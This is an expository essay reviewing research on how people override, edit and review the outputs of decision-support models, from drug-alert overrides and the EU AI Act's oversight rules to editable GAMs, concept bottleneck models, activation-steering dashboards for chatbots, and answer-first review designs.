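When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn that the dose is too high or that the patient is allergic. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list. In a review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Override rates alone do not show whether doctors were wrong to override, since many alerts are unnecessary and seeing too many of them wears people down. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts in outpatient care. The researchers then checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged 53% of them appropriate. This proportion was 92% for allergy alerts but 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function.

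The difference probably depends on what the doctor knows. Allergy records are often old or vague, and a doctor can ask the patient what happened. An alert about kidney function usually relies on a blood test and a dosing rule, and the doctor rarely has better information about either. A hospital could therefore make allergy alerts easy to override and require more evidence to dismiss a kidney alert.

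When an interface asks reviewers why they are overriding a recommendation, the reason they give may not be true. Slight and colleagues (2013) examined overrides of drug interaction alerts. In 121 of the overrides they considered appropriate, the prescriber's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. The patients' records showed this monitoring in only 43 cases (36%).

The prescribers may have meant what they selected and then forgotten, but either way the software did nothing to carry out the intention they recorded. A better screen could offer to order the blood test as soon as the doctor selects "will monitor". The loan officer's reason is more useful if she has to attach the hospital letter, because a colleague can then check it. A free-text box that accepts "customer seems reliable" mostly adds typing, whether the override is good or bad.

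### What EU law requires

Some organizations will have to provide an override control whether or not it improves accuracy. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Providers have to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

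- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not require a particular form of override, such as free adjustment or override with stated reasons. But a bank would struggle to show that its officers could disregard a recommended credit score if they could move it by only 2 points and had no other way to depart from it. When a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data such as their face, the article requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people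 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under the Act as passed, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A bank therefore needs to check which date is in force.

### Whether people can do the job

The policy researcher Ben Green objects that rules of this kind assume reviewers can reliably spot a model's errors, which people mostly cannot do. Without that ability, a legal right to override will not protect the public. It may do harm by making a poor system look safe and by shifting the blame for its mistakes from the organization that chose it to the employee who approved its output. Green would instead require an organization to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight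 works, before it puts the system into use.

Much of the laboratory evidence supports him. Participants in the Swiss experiment corrected large errors less often than small ones. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) had people judge defendants in two simulations, and incorrect AI support swayed their judgments. People seem to favor human oversight regardless of how well it works. When Sele and Chugunova asked their participants how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, the average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

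The Allegheny screeners are evidence against Green's objection. They had their own source of information, had done the job without the model, and had the authority to disagree with the model, whereas people in the student forecasting experiments had only the facts the model had already used. Green's objection is therefore strongest where an organization adds a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and output.

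One reply to Green is that organizations can supply the missing ability by designing the screen and the job better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, starts from four conditions for effective oversight proposed by earlier researchers. An override button meets only the first, which is the power to intervene. The reviewer also needs enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own conduct (they must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly.

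Faas and colleagues held workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students in psychology or computer science. The language model o4-mini had already graded two exercises with 41 answers each, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its work, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI system's. They soon found that they didn't have time for this and that it saved no work, and many felt frustrated or useless. One participant knew that the task was to oversee the AI system, but said that the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. When they discussed the task afterwards, participants came up with better strategies, such as looking first at answers with full marks or none, at unusual answers, or at students who had narrowly failed.

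The participants then designed screens on paper. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, so a reviewer could go straight to the ones that mattered. Two groups left out an accept or reject button for each test because it would have pushed people back into checking everything. Another idea was to separate finding errors from fixing them. These choices depart from the usual review screen, which asks for a verdict on every case, and they could save a great deal of time. They also leave some answers unchecked, so an error outside the selected groups will get through.

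Motives affected which errors people were willing to correct. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking marks away. Another looked for students whom the AI had failed unfairly, and found the work more satisfying. If most reviewers share these feelings, they will correct marks that are too low and leave those that are too high, much as the supply-chain forecasters leaned towards optimism. Showing reviewers how often they have raised and lowered marks could make this pattern visible.

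Faas and colleagues used the workshops and research on job satisfaction to draw up twelve points for designers to consider, including varied work, a clear role, contact with colleagues and some freedom over how to check. The suggestions are sensible, and the workshops give a convincing account of how oversight can go wrong even when people know the subject. However, the study did not measure how many grading errors anyone caught, and nobody has tested the paper designs against an ordinary screen. Green asks for evidence that reviewers catch errors, and Faas and colleagues offer a plan instead. A university could begin to collect that evidence by adding answers with deliberately wrong marks to each batch and counting how many its graders find.

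## Letting the reviewer edit the model itself

An override settles only one case. The next customer who missed payments while in hospital will get the same low score, and an officer will have to override it again. If this happens often, the bank may prefer to change the model.

The loan model subtracts 4 points for each missed payment. If an analyst cuts that to 2, the customer with three missed payments scores 63 instead of 57, and the model recommends approval. But the new penalty applies to every applicant. If 1,500 of the bank's 10,000 applicants a year have missed payments, and only 30 of those have a hospital letter, the analyst has also raised 1,470 other scores for no good reason.

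A mistaken edit to the model affects every later case it applies to, whereas a mistaken override harms only one, whose file the loan officer at least had in front of her. Reviewers may not notice a bad edit because each recommendation looks normal. Restoring the old model doesn't reverse the loans the bank has made in the meantime. Anyone editing the model therefore needs to test the change on many past cases and see which groups it affects, and the bank needs a record of who changed what and why.

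### Reshaping a model's curves

The loan formula is a simple example of a generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up one curve for each input:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

β₀ is a constant, x₁ to xₖ are the inputs, and each f is a curve that gives the contribution of one input at each of its values. In the loan formula every curve is a straight line, but a GAM's curves can bend and jump. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the total is the log odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no"), which software converts into a probability. Changing one curve leaves the others as they were.

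Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors and data scientists edit these curves with a mouse. An edit goes as follows:

1. The user chooses an input, such as age, and sees its curve.
2. The user selects part of the curve and changes it. The tools can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it, set it to zero, or make it only rise or only fall with as little change as possible.
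3. A panel immediately recalculates the model's accuracy on a sample of cases. It can show the result for everyone, for the cases in the selected part, or for a group such as women.
4. Another panel shows how the people in the selected part differ from everyone else, starting with the inputs on which they differ most.
5. The user discards the edit or adds it to a history, with a note explaining the reason. The user can return to any earlier version.
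6. Before saving the model, the user has to look through all the edits and confirm them.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. For one patient, the constant and every curve except age add up to −1.5. The age curve adds 0.1 from 81 to 86, then jumps to 0.4 at 87. The patient's predicted risk is 19.8% at 86 and 25.0% a year later. A doctor who knows no medical reason for the jump selects ages 81 to 87 and draws a straight line, which rises by 0.05 a year. The curve now adds 0.35 at age 86, so the risk at that age becomes:

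1 / (1 + e^(1.5 − 0.35)) = 24.0%

### What the clinicians changed

One of the two physicians on Wang's team helped make almost exactly this edit to a model trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model also gave patients over 100 about the same predicted risk as people 30 years younger. The team had no good evidence that such old patients were safer, so they raised the predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients.

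That edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients, or two patients. But only 28 people in the sample were in the selected age range, so the edit produced a new error for one in 14 of them. An editor who watched only the overall accuracy would have seen almost no change. The other panel showed that the people affected were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

The model had also learned that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, probably because doctors treated them sooner and more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home. The team set the effect of asthma to zero.

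The accuracy panel is little help in judging an edit like this. If patients with asthma died less often in the records, removing the pattern will tend to make the model look less accurate, even if it makes admissions safer. The panel can reveal an accidental edit, but the doctor must rely on their own knowledge to judge whether a deliberate departure from the data is right.

The other physician edited a model that predicted which children should receive treatment for sepsis, using records of 26,564 patients. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether fever-reducing drugs would work. The physician levelled the dip, fearing that it might cause a child to miss treatment, and said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood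 pressure. Some of those readings were probably measurement errors, but a false alarm seemed better than a missed case.

Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there. They report no results for patients, so the edits, though medically plausible, are unproven.

### Disagreement among editors

Wang and colleagues also gave seven data scientists GAM Changer and a model of loan repayment. On average, they rated GAM Changer 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment. Many already altered their models at work by removing inputs or retraining until the curves looked right. Two had to remove odd patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants.

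The participants disagreed about what to change. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since someone without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score for these people anyway, one because other inputs already covered experience and the other because a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another kept the overall trend and only smoothed out small bumps, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert.

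All of these positions are defensible, and the software would have accepted any of them. Wang and colleagues warn that their safeguards cannot guarantee that users will not add bias or deliberately manipulate predictions. The history helps an auditor find such an edit later, but a bank that wants to prevent one needs a second person to approve edits before they take effect. The study did not measure whether users' edits improved the model.

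### Correcting an email sorter

An earlier experiment did measure this, with a simpler model. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) proposed that a system should explain its predictions and let the user correct the explanation. The explanation should be accurate and complete without overwhelming the user. The user should be able to act on it directly, see even the small effects of a change, and reverse any change, and the system should always honor the user's corrections. Reversibility matters because users can make predictions worse, and because they experiment more freely when they can undo a change.

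Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into folders for hockey and baseball. It showed a bar for each word it based its predictions on, and users could add words, remove them or drag a bar to change a word's importance. They could undo any number of these changes. Arrows showed which predictions had become more or less confident, and a grey background marked messages that had just switched folders.

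The program estimated how strongly a word suggested a topic from the word's share of all the words in that topic's messages:

share = (occurrences of the word + its extra count) / (total occurrences + total extra counts)

The extra count is normally 1, and dragging a bar upwards increases it. Suppose "Stanley" appears three times in the hockey messages and the formula's denominator is 100, so the word's share is 4 / 100, or 4%. If the user raises the extra count to 5, the share becomes 8 / 104, or 7.7%. The larger denominator also reduces the share of every other hockey word, for example from 5% to 4.8%. Even in this simple model, editing one word affects words the user did not touch, which is a good reason to show changed predictions as well as changed settings.

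Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people without much programming experience 30 minutes to make the sorter as accurate as possible. The sorter started with only ten labelled messages. Forty people used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version that let them label messages but not see or edit the words.

| | Labels only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| Understanding of the sorter, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
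| F1 score of the sorter people used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score when retrained on every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed messages and false matches. Each action by an EluciDebug user improved the sorter about twice as much as an action by someone who could only label. But the labelling group supplied almost four times as many examples, and a sorter that used every word in those examples did best.

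Editing therefore helped most when examples were scarce. A bank with years of repayment records has plenty of examples, so hand edits are more useful where the records are misleading, as in the asthma case, or where circumstances are new. EluciDebug users had explanations, editing and undo together, so the experiment does not show how much undo contributed.

### Correcting a concept inside a neural network

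A neural network has no short list of curves or words to edit. One solution is to build the network so that it has to pass through ideas that people understand. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts from the input, such as whether a bird in a photograph has a striped chest, and then uses only those concepts to predict the answer:

concepts: c = g(x)

answer: y = f(c)

If the model has missed the stripes, a reviewer can switch that concept on, and the model recalculates the answer from the corrected list. This is narrower than editing a GAM because it changes only one case and leaves the rule f that turns concepts into answers the same.

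Automated tests suggest that such corrections can help a great deal. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a network describes an image in words and a classifier predicts the class from that description. Adding one concept typical of the correct class raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. However, the software that added the concept had access to the correct class, whereas a human reviewer has to find the mistaken concept without knowing the answer.

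In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. Seven of the twelve made a total of 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often made the list of concepts more accurate but not the resulting diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently than people expected. A second study, in which 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice, also found no significant gain in accuracy from changing concepts.

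Twelve experts are too few to rule out a useful benefit, and the sliders let people give a yes-or-no concept an intermediate value. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) used simple switches in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* and analysed results from 705 people. In one study, participants had to spot fraudulent emails using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they had to distinguish two species of sparrow by visible features. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight.

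| What participants saw | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

With editable concepts, participants in the sparrow study accepted 89% of the model's correct answers and overrode 60% of its wrong ones. That is about 12 corrective and 9 detrimental overrides in every hundred decisions, so their accuracy was slightly higher than the model's 80%. They also changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correct ones (33% versus 5%). With the vaguer email concepts, the figures were 22% and 9%.

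Bogani and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that the ability to change concepts is especially valuable. People who could change concepts scored at most one point higher than people who could only see them. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people shown only the answer, but the remaining people chose to make changes and may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because careful people may gain more from looking closely at a bird than at an email.

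### Changing a chatbot's picture of its user

Most large language models have no built-in list of concepts, so researchers look for concepts in the models' activations, the numbers a network calculates as it processes text. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B.

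Their dashboard, TalkTuner, sits beside the chat and shows the most likely value of each attribute, with a percentage for confidence. The user can pin an attribute, for example by setting "male" to 100%, and the chatbot then writes its answer again. The pin works by pushing the activations in a direction that the researchers have associated with the attribute:

new activations = old activations + N × direction

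N sets the strength of the push. Chen's team set it to 8 in their tests and applied the push in ten of the network's layers. The pin does not change the model's permanent settings, and the user can remove it at any time.

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. They strongly wanted to see the attributes (6.11 out of 7) and to control them (6.00). Nearly half found biased answers by changing an attribute and comparing the results. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low and got an eight-day trip. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

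The dashboard exposed behaviour that an ordinary chat would have hidden. The study did not test whether people made better decisions, and the display was often wrong. After six turns of conversation, it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

Other dashboards show traits of the chatbot itself, such as empathy or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but do not let people change them. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people designed chatbots for emotional support. Those who saw the trait scores trusted their chatbot more, but they revised it no more often and ended up with similar chatbots. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a later experiment with 246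 people, found that trait displays did help people anticipate and evaluate a chatbot's behaviour and reduced their overconfidence. A display that updated throughout the conversation worked better than a fixed one. The effects were modest, about a third of a standard deviation.

### Tools for specialists

Researchers have more powerful controls. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, sort existing tools by whether people can inspect a network's internals, steer them by degrees or make a targeted edit. Seven of the eleven interfaces they list allow some kind of change, but TalkTuner is the only one of the seven meant for ordinary users. Three of the others work on language models:

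| Tool | What it displays | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Tracer | A graph of the internal features that led to an output and the connections between them | The activity of features, to see the effect on later steps and the output |
| Goodfire Ember | Internal features associated with concepts and behaviours | How strongly those features influence the model |
| Assistant Axis | Two chats side by side, one with a limit on the model's activations and one without | The limit, which keeps the model closer to the manner of a helpful assistant |

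A feature here is a pattern of activity that researchers have linked to a meaning. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very large collection. Changing a feature's activity affects the model only while the change is applied, but editing the model's weights, the values it learned in training, affects every later use. Editing weights therefore needs the same safeguards as editing a GAM.

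Huang and colleagues imagine a tool for recruiters that would compare two CVs that differ only in the university named, show where the model's processing diverges, and let the recruiter suppress the cause of the difference. Their paper is conceptual and includes no user study, so it is unknown whether a recruiter could use such a control to correct bad recommendations without making good ones worse.

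### When a label does not match its effect

Each of these controls has a label, such as "asthma", "striped chest" or "low socioeconomic status". The user decides what to change by reading the label, so a misleading label can lead to a harmful edit.

The label on a GAM curve is exact in the sense that the model uses that curve in its calculation. Some GAMs, including the two medical ones, also have terms that combine two inputs, so editing the age curve can leave part of the effect of age in place. A reviewer also may not be able to tell from the label why a pattern exists. The asthma curve, for example, reflected both the illness and the better care that patients with asthma received. A doctor can work that out from knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

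In a neural network, the label given to a part may not describe what that part calculates. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how the parts of a network produce its behaviour. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a description of what a part does is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it. Probes find activity that correlates with a concept, but the model may not use that activity to produce its answer. Some image models have identified fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them, so a feature labelled "fish" in such a model might respond to fingers.

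Experiments with TalkTuner give some reassurance that its controls affect the behaviour their labels describe. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute and generated answers with the attribute pushed in opposite directions. Another language model, GPT-4, could tell which answer went with which setting 93% to 100% of the time. The display could also be informative when it was wrong about the person. One man's dashboard classed him as female, which was consistent with the dresses the chatbot was suggesting.

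In the same experiments, the probes that were best at reading the attributes were worse at changing them, with success rates of 80% to 93%. TalkTuner therefore uses one set of probes for the display and another for the controls. Users see a single bar for gender and cannot tell that it relies on two sets of probes.

The test also counted an edit as successful if the answer changed in the expected direction, even if other things changed too. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot originally suggested both direct and connecting flights. With socioeconomic status set to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user might expect that setting to produce cheaper suggestions, but not a false statement about which flights exist. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the four attributes were independent inside the model. If they aren't, changing one might alter another.

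Labels can vary in quality even within one display. Karny and colleagues checked the trait scores in their 2025 study by giving the chatbot instructions that called for different levels of each trait. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to invent facts. The screen showed all of them the same way. In the 2026 study, which used a larger model and left out hallucination, the figure was at least 90% for all six traits. Both checks compared the scores with the chatbot's instructions rather than with what it went on to say.

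Newer techniques still have this problem. Huang and colleagues note that pushing activations in a chosen direction can affect unrelated behaviour and may not work in situations unlike those used to find the direction. A sparse autoencoder may split one concept across several features, so suppressing the feature labelled with that concept could leave much of it in place. Some tools use a second language model to describe activations in words, but these descriptions may be fabricated.

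An editing screen should therefore show how an edit changes a wide range of outputs, including ones that ought to stay the same. TalkTuner rewrites the current answer after an edit, so a user could see that a suggested holiday had become shorter but not that the chatbot's advice about loans had changed. A bank could run the edited model on several thousand past applications and have someone read a sample of the changed recommendations before an officer sees any of the model's output.

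The bank could also choose an edit whose effect is easier to predict. For the hospital letters, it could leave the penalty for missed payments alone and add an input for payments missed during a documented illness, which would cancel the penalty for those payments only. The customer in the example would score 69, and the 1,470 applicants without a letter would keep their scores.

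## Recording the reviewer's own answer first

The bank could also keep the model unchanged and change when the loan officer sees its recommendation. In the loan example, the score of 48 and the word "refuse" were on her screen before she opened the file. In a two-step review, she would first read the file and record a provisional decision. She would then see the recommendation and confirm or revise her decision before it became final.

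A screen can also time the recommendation in other ways:

- **At once:** it appears together with the case.
- **On request:** the reviewer has to press a button to see it.
- **After a delay:** the reviewer has to wait, for example for 30 seconds.
- **Never:** the system offers evidence for and against each possible answer, and the reviewer chooses.

### Why the order might matter

The usual argument for asking first is that it reduces anchoring on the recommendation. An officer who first sees a recommendation to refuse may look mainly for facts that support a refusal, and stop when she finds some. If she has already decided to approve, the disagreement gives her a reason to look again.

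*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment, with 312 recruits, that varied the position of an anchor. It measured anchoring as follows:

anchoring index = |estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

An index of 0 means the estimate equals the anchor, so lower values mean stronger anchoring. The index averaged 0.51 when the anchor came before the information people needed for their estimate, and 0.68 when it came afterwards. If the anchor were 100 and the true value 200, those averages would correspond to estimates of 151 and 168.

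An AI recommendation can strongly influence reviewers even after they have recorded their own answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed cases alone and then again with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway from their first answer to the AI's (a weight of advice of 0.51). The advice influenced them whether following it would improve or worsen their accuracy, and it influenced them more under time pressure.

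### Veterinary radiologists

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared showing AI advice before and after reviewers gave their own answers. The reviewers were 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings on each as present or absent. An AI system gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output immediately. The other eight saw it after recording their own answers, which they could then revise. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the same images earlier.

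| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Consistency between radiologists (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

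*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most, so that the majority verdict was most reliable.

Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start agreed with more of them, both right and wrong, than radiologists who answered first. In the two starred rows, sensitivity (d′) was about 2.1 for those who saw the AI's answers from the start and 2.0 for those who answered first. The criterion (c) was 0.72 and 0.57, respectively. Answering first therefore seems to have made radiologists more willing to override the AI, but no better at choosing when to do so.

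The AI's flags provide clearer evidence of anchoring. The AI's confidence was almost the same for findings just below and just above the 60% threshold, but it flagged only those above it. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first marked 25% and 40%. The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists examined these more carefully anyway.

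Showing the AI's output at once improved accuracy marginally at most. The AI alone scored 94%, but overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only about 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored about 93%. The greater consistency also has a drawback, since people who follow the same AI can share its mistakes.

Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start rated it higher, although with so few participants some of the differences could be due to chance. They gave it an average of 4.2 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 2.5 from those who answered first, even though the two groups took about the same time. They were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged (11% versus 6%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the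 start thought about them more, while those who answered first considered the question already settled.

### Forcing people to think

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person think. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions for AI recommendations and analysed results from 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

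Two ordinary screens showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Of the three forcing screens, one made people request the suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one made them answer first. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
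| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing screens reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still made far more errors than they would have made working alone. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that people using the forcing screens did about five percentage points worse on the meals the AI got right, which cancelled out most of the benefit. The three forcing screens did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a first answer over adding a delay or a button.

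People rated the forcing screens as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. Across all the screens that showed AI suggestions, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. In the upper half, the forcing screens cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard. But when the AI was wrong, both halves found the right ingredient to remove much more often, rising from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. The difference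 between the halves was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement.

Forcing methods do not always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. The failure was most pronounced among people with a low need for cognition.

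### Doctors and a chatbot

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors worked through written cases based on real patients, listing possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. Those who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's response and 82% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the other group's score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

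The trial also found that the chatbot anchored on doctors' answers. Doctors who answered first pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering their answers. In 48% of a sample of these cases, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. When it had not seen a doctor's answers, its diagnoses matched all three of a doctor's for the same case only 3% of the time.

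A second opinion copied from the first is of little use, and the agreement may make a wrong answer look safer. The loan model does not have this problem because the officer's provisional decision is not one of its inputs. A bank using a language model should get the model's recommendation before giving it the officer's answer.

### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), by Tim Miller, proposes that systems should often withhold recommendations altogether. The reviewer chooses a hypothesis, and the system presents evidence for and against it.

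Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates a weight of evidence for each fact:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true / probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose 30% of customers who default have three missed payments on file, compared with 10% of those who repay. The missed payments then have a weight of ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 1.10 in favour of default. If 40% of defaulters and 60% of repayers have at least $1,000 in savings, the savings have a weight of −0.41. For a customer with both, the total is 0.69, which doubles the odds of default. Adding the weights assumes that the two facts are independent within each group.

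Le and colleagues asked people to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. Some saw a recommendation with the evidence for it, and others saw the evidence for all three answers but no recommendation. The second group made better decisions and relied less on wrong predictions, but was also slightly more likely to reject correct ones.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such gain. Participants used 20 facts about a person to estimate the chance that the person earned more than the median income. They could press buttons to see the evidence on each side, but they made little use of it and their estimates were not significantly better. Le's participants saw some evidence without asking for it, which may explain the different results, but the tasks also differed.

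In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found equal accuracy but a shift in how people decided. They asked 290 people to judge whether 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI, some saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. People took 28.9 seconds on average with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds with evidence alone.

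In this experiment, c measures how much evidence people needed before they said a theme was present, not how readily they overrode the AI. Without AI, c was about 1.2, a strong lean towards "absent". Plain recommendations lowered it by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, because overall accuracy does not reveal it. They give the example of a forensic analyst who needs less evidence to name a suspect. The concern is reasonable when false accusations are especially harmful. But people without AI leaned so heavily towards "absent" that a lower threshold was not necessarily worse. The gap between plain recommendations and evidence alone was also only 0.10.

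### Two suggestions, or part of the task

Another compromise is to show more than one possible answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on 122 questions that GPT-5-mini was relatively unsure about. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

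The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The display therefore helped people adopt right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

In a different design, the model divided each question into an average of about nine smaller tasks. People answered the tasks on which the model was less than 80% confident, and the model combined the results. This design did not show the same asymmetry. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people working without seeing the model's answers, but they say in describing the method that the screen displayed its proposed answers, so the reason is unclear.

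Dividing up the task raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on a set of expert science questions, although both sets were small. It did not help people detect deception. For instance, the model split a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

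### When the extra step is worth the time

Suppose a two-step review affected loan officers as it did the radiologists on the findings with the most reliable answers. The officers would override 66% of wrong recommendations instead of 62%, and 6% of correct ones instead of 4%. If the model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, they would override 4 more wrong recommendations and 18 more correct ones. Ignoring any extra time, the two-step review would be worthwhile only if missing an error did more than 4.5 times as much harm as overriding a correct recommendation.

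The time added by answering first varies. The radiologists took no longer, while the doctors took 57 seconds longer on cases that lasted around 11 minutes. The doctors' increase was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. Answering first is likely to add much more time where a recommendation would otherwise save the reviewer from doing the task at all. The graders who had about 15 seconds per exam answer could not have marked every answer themselves first.

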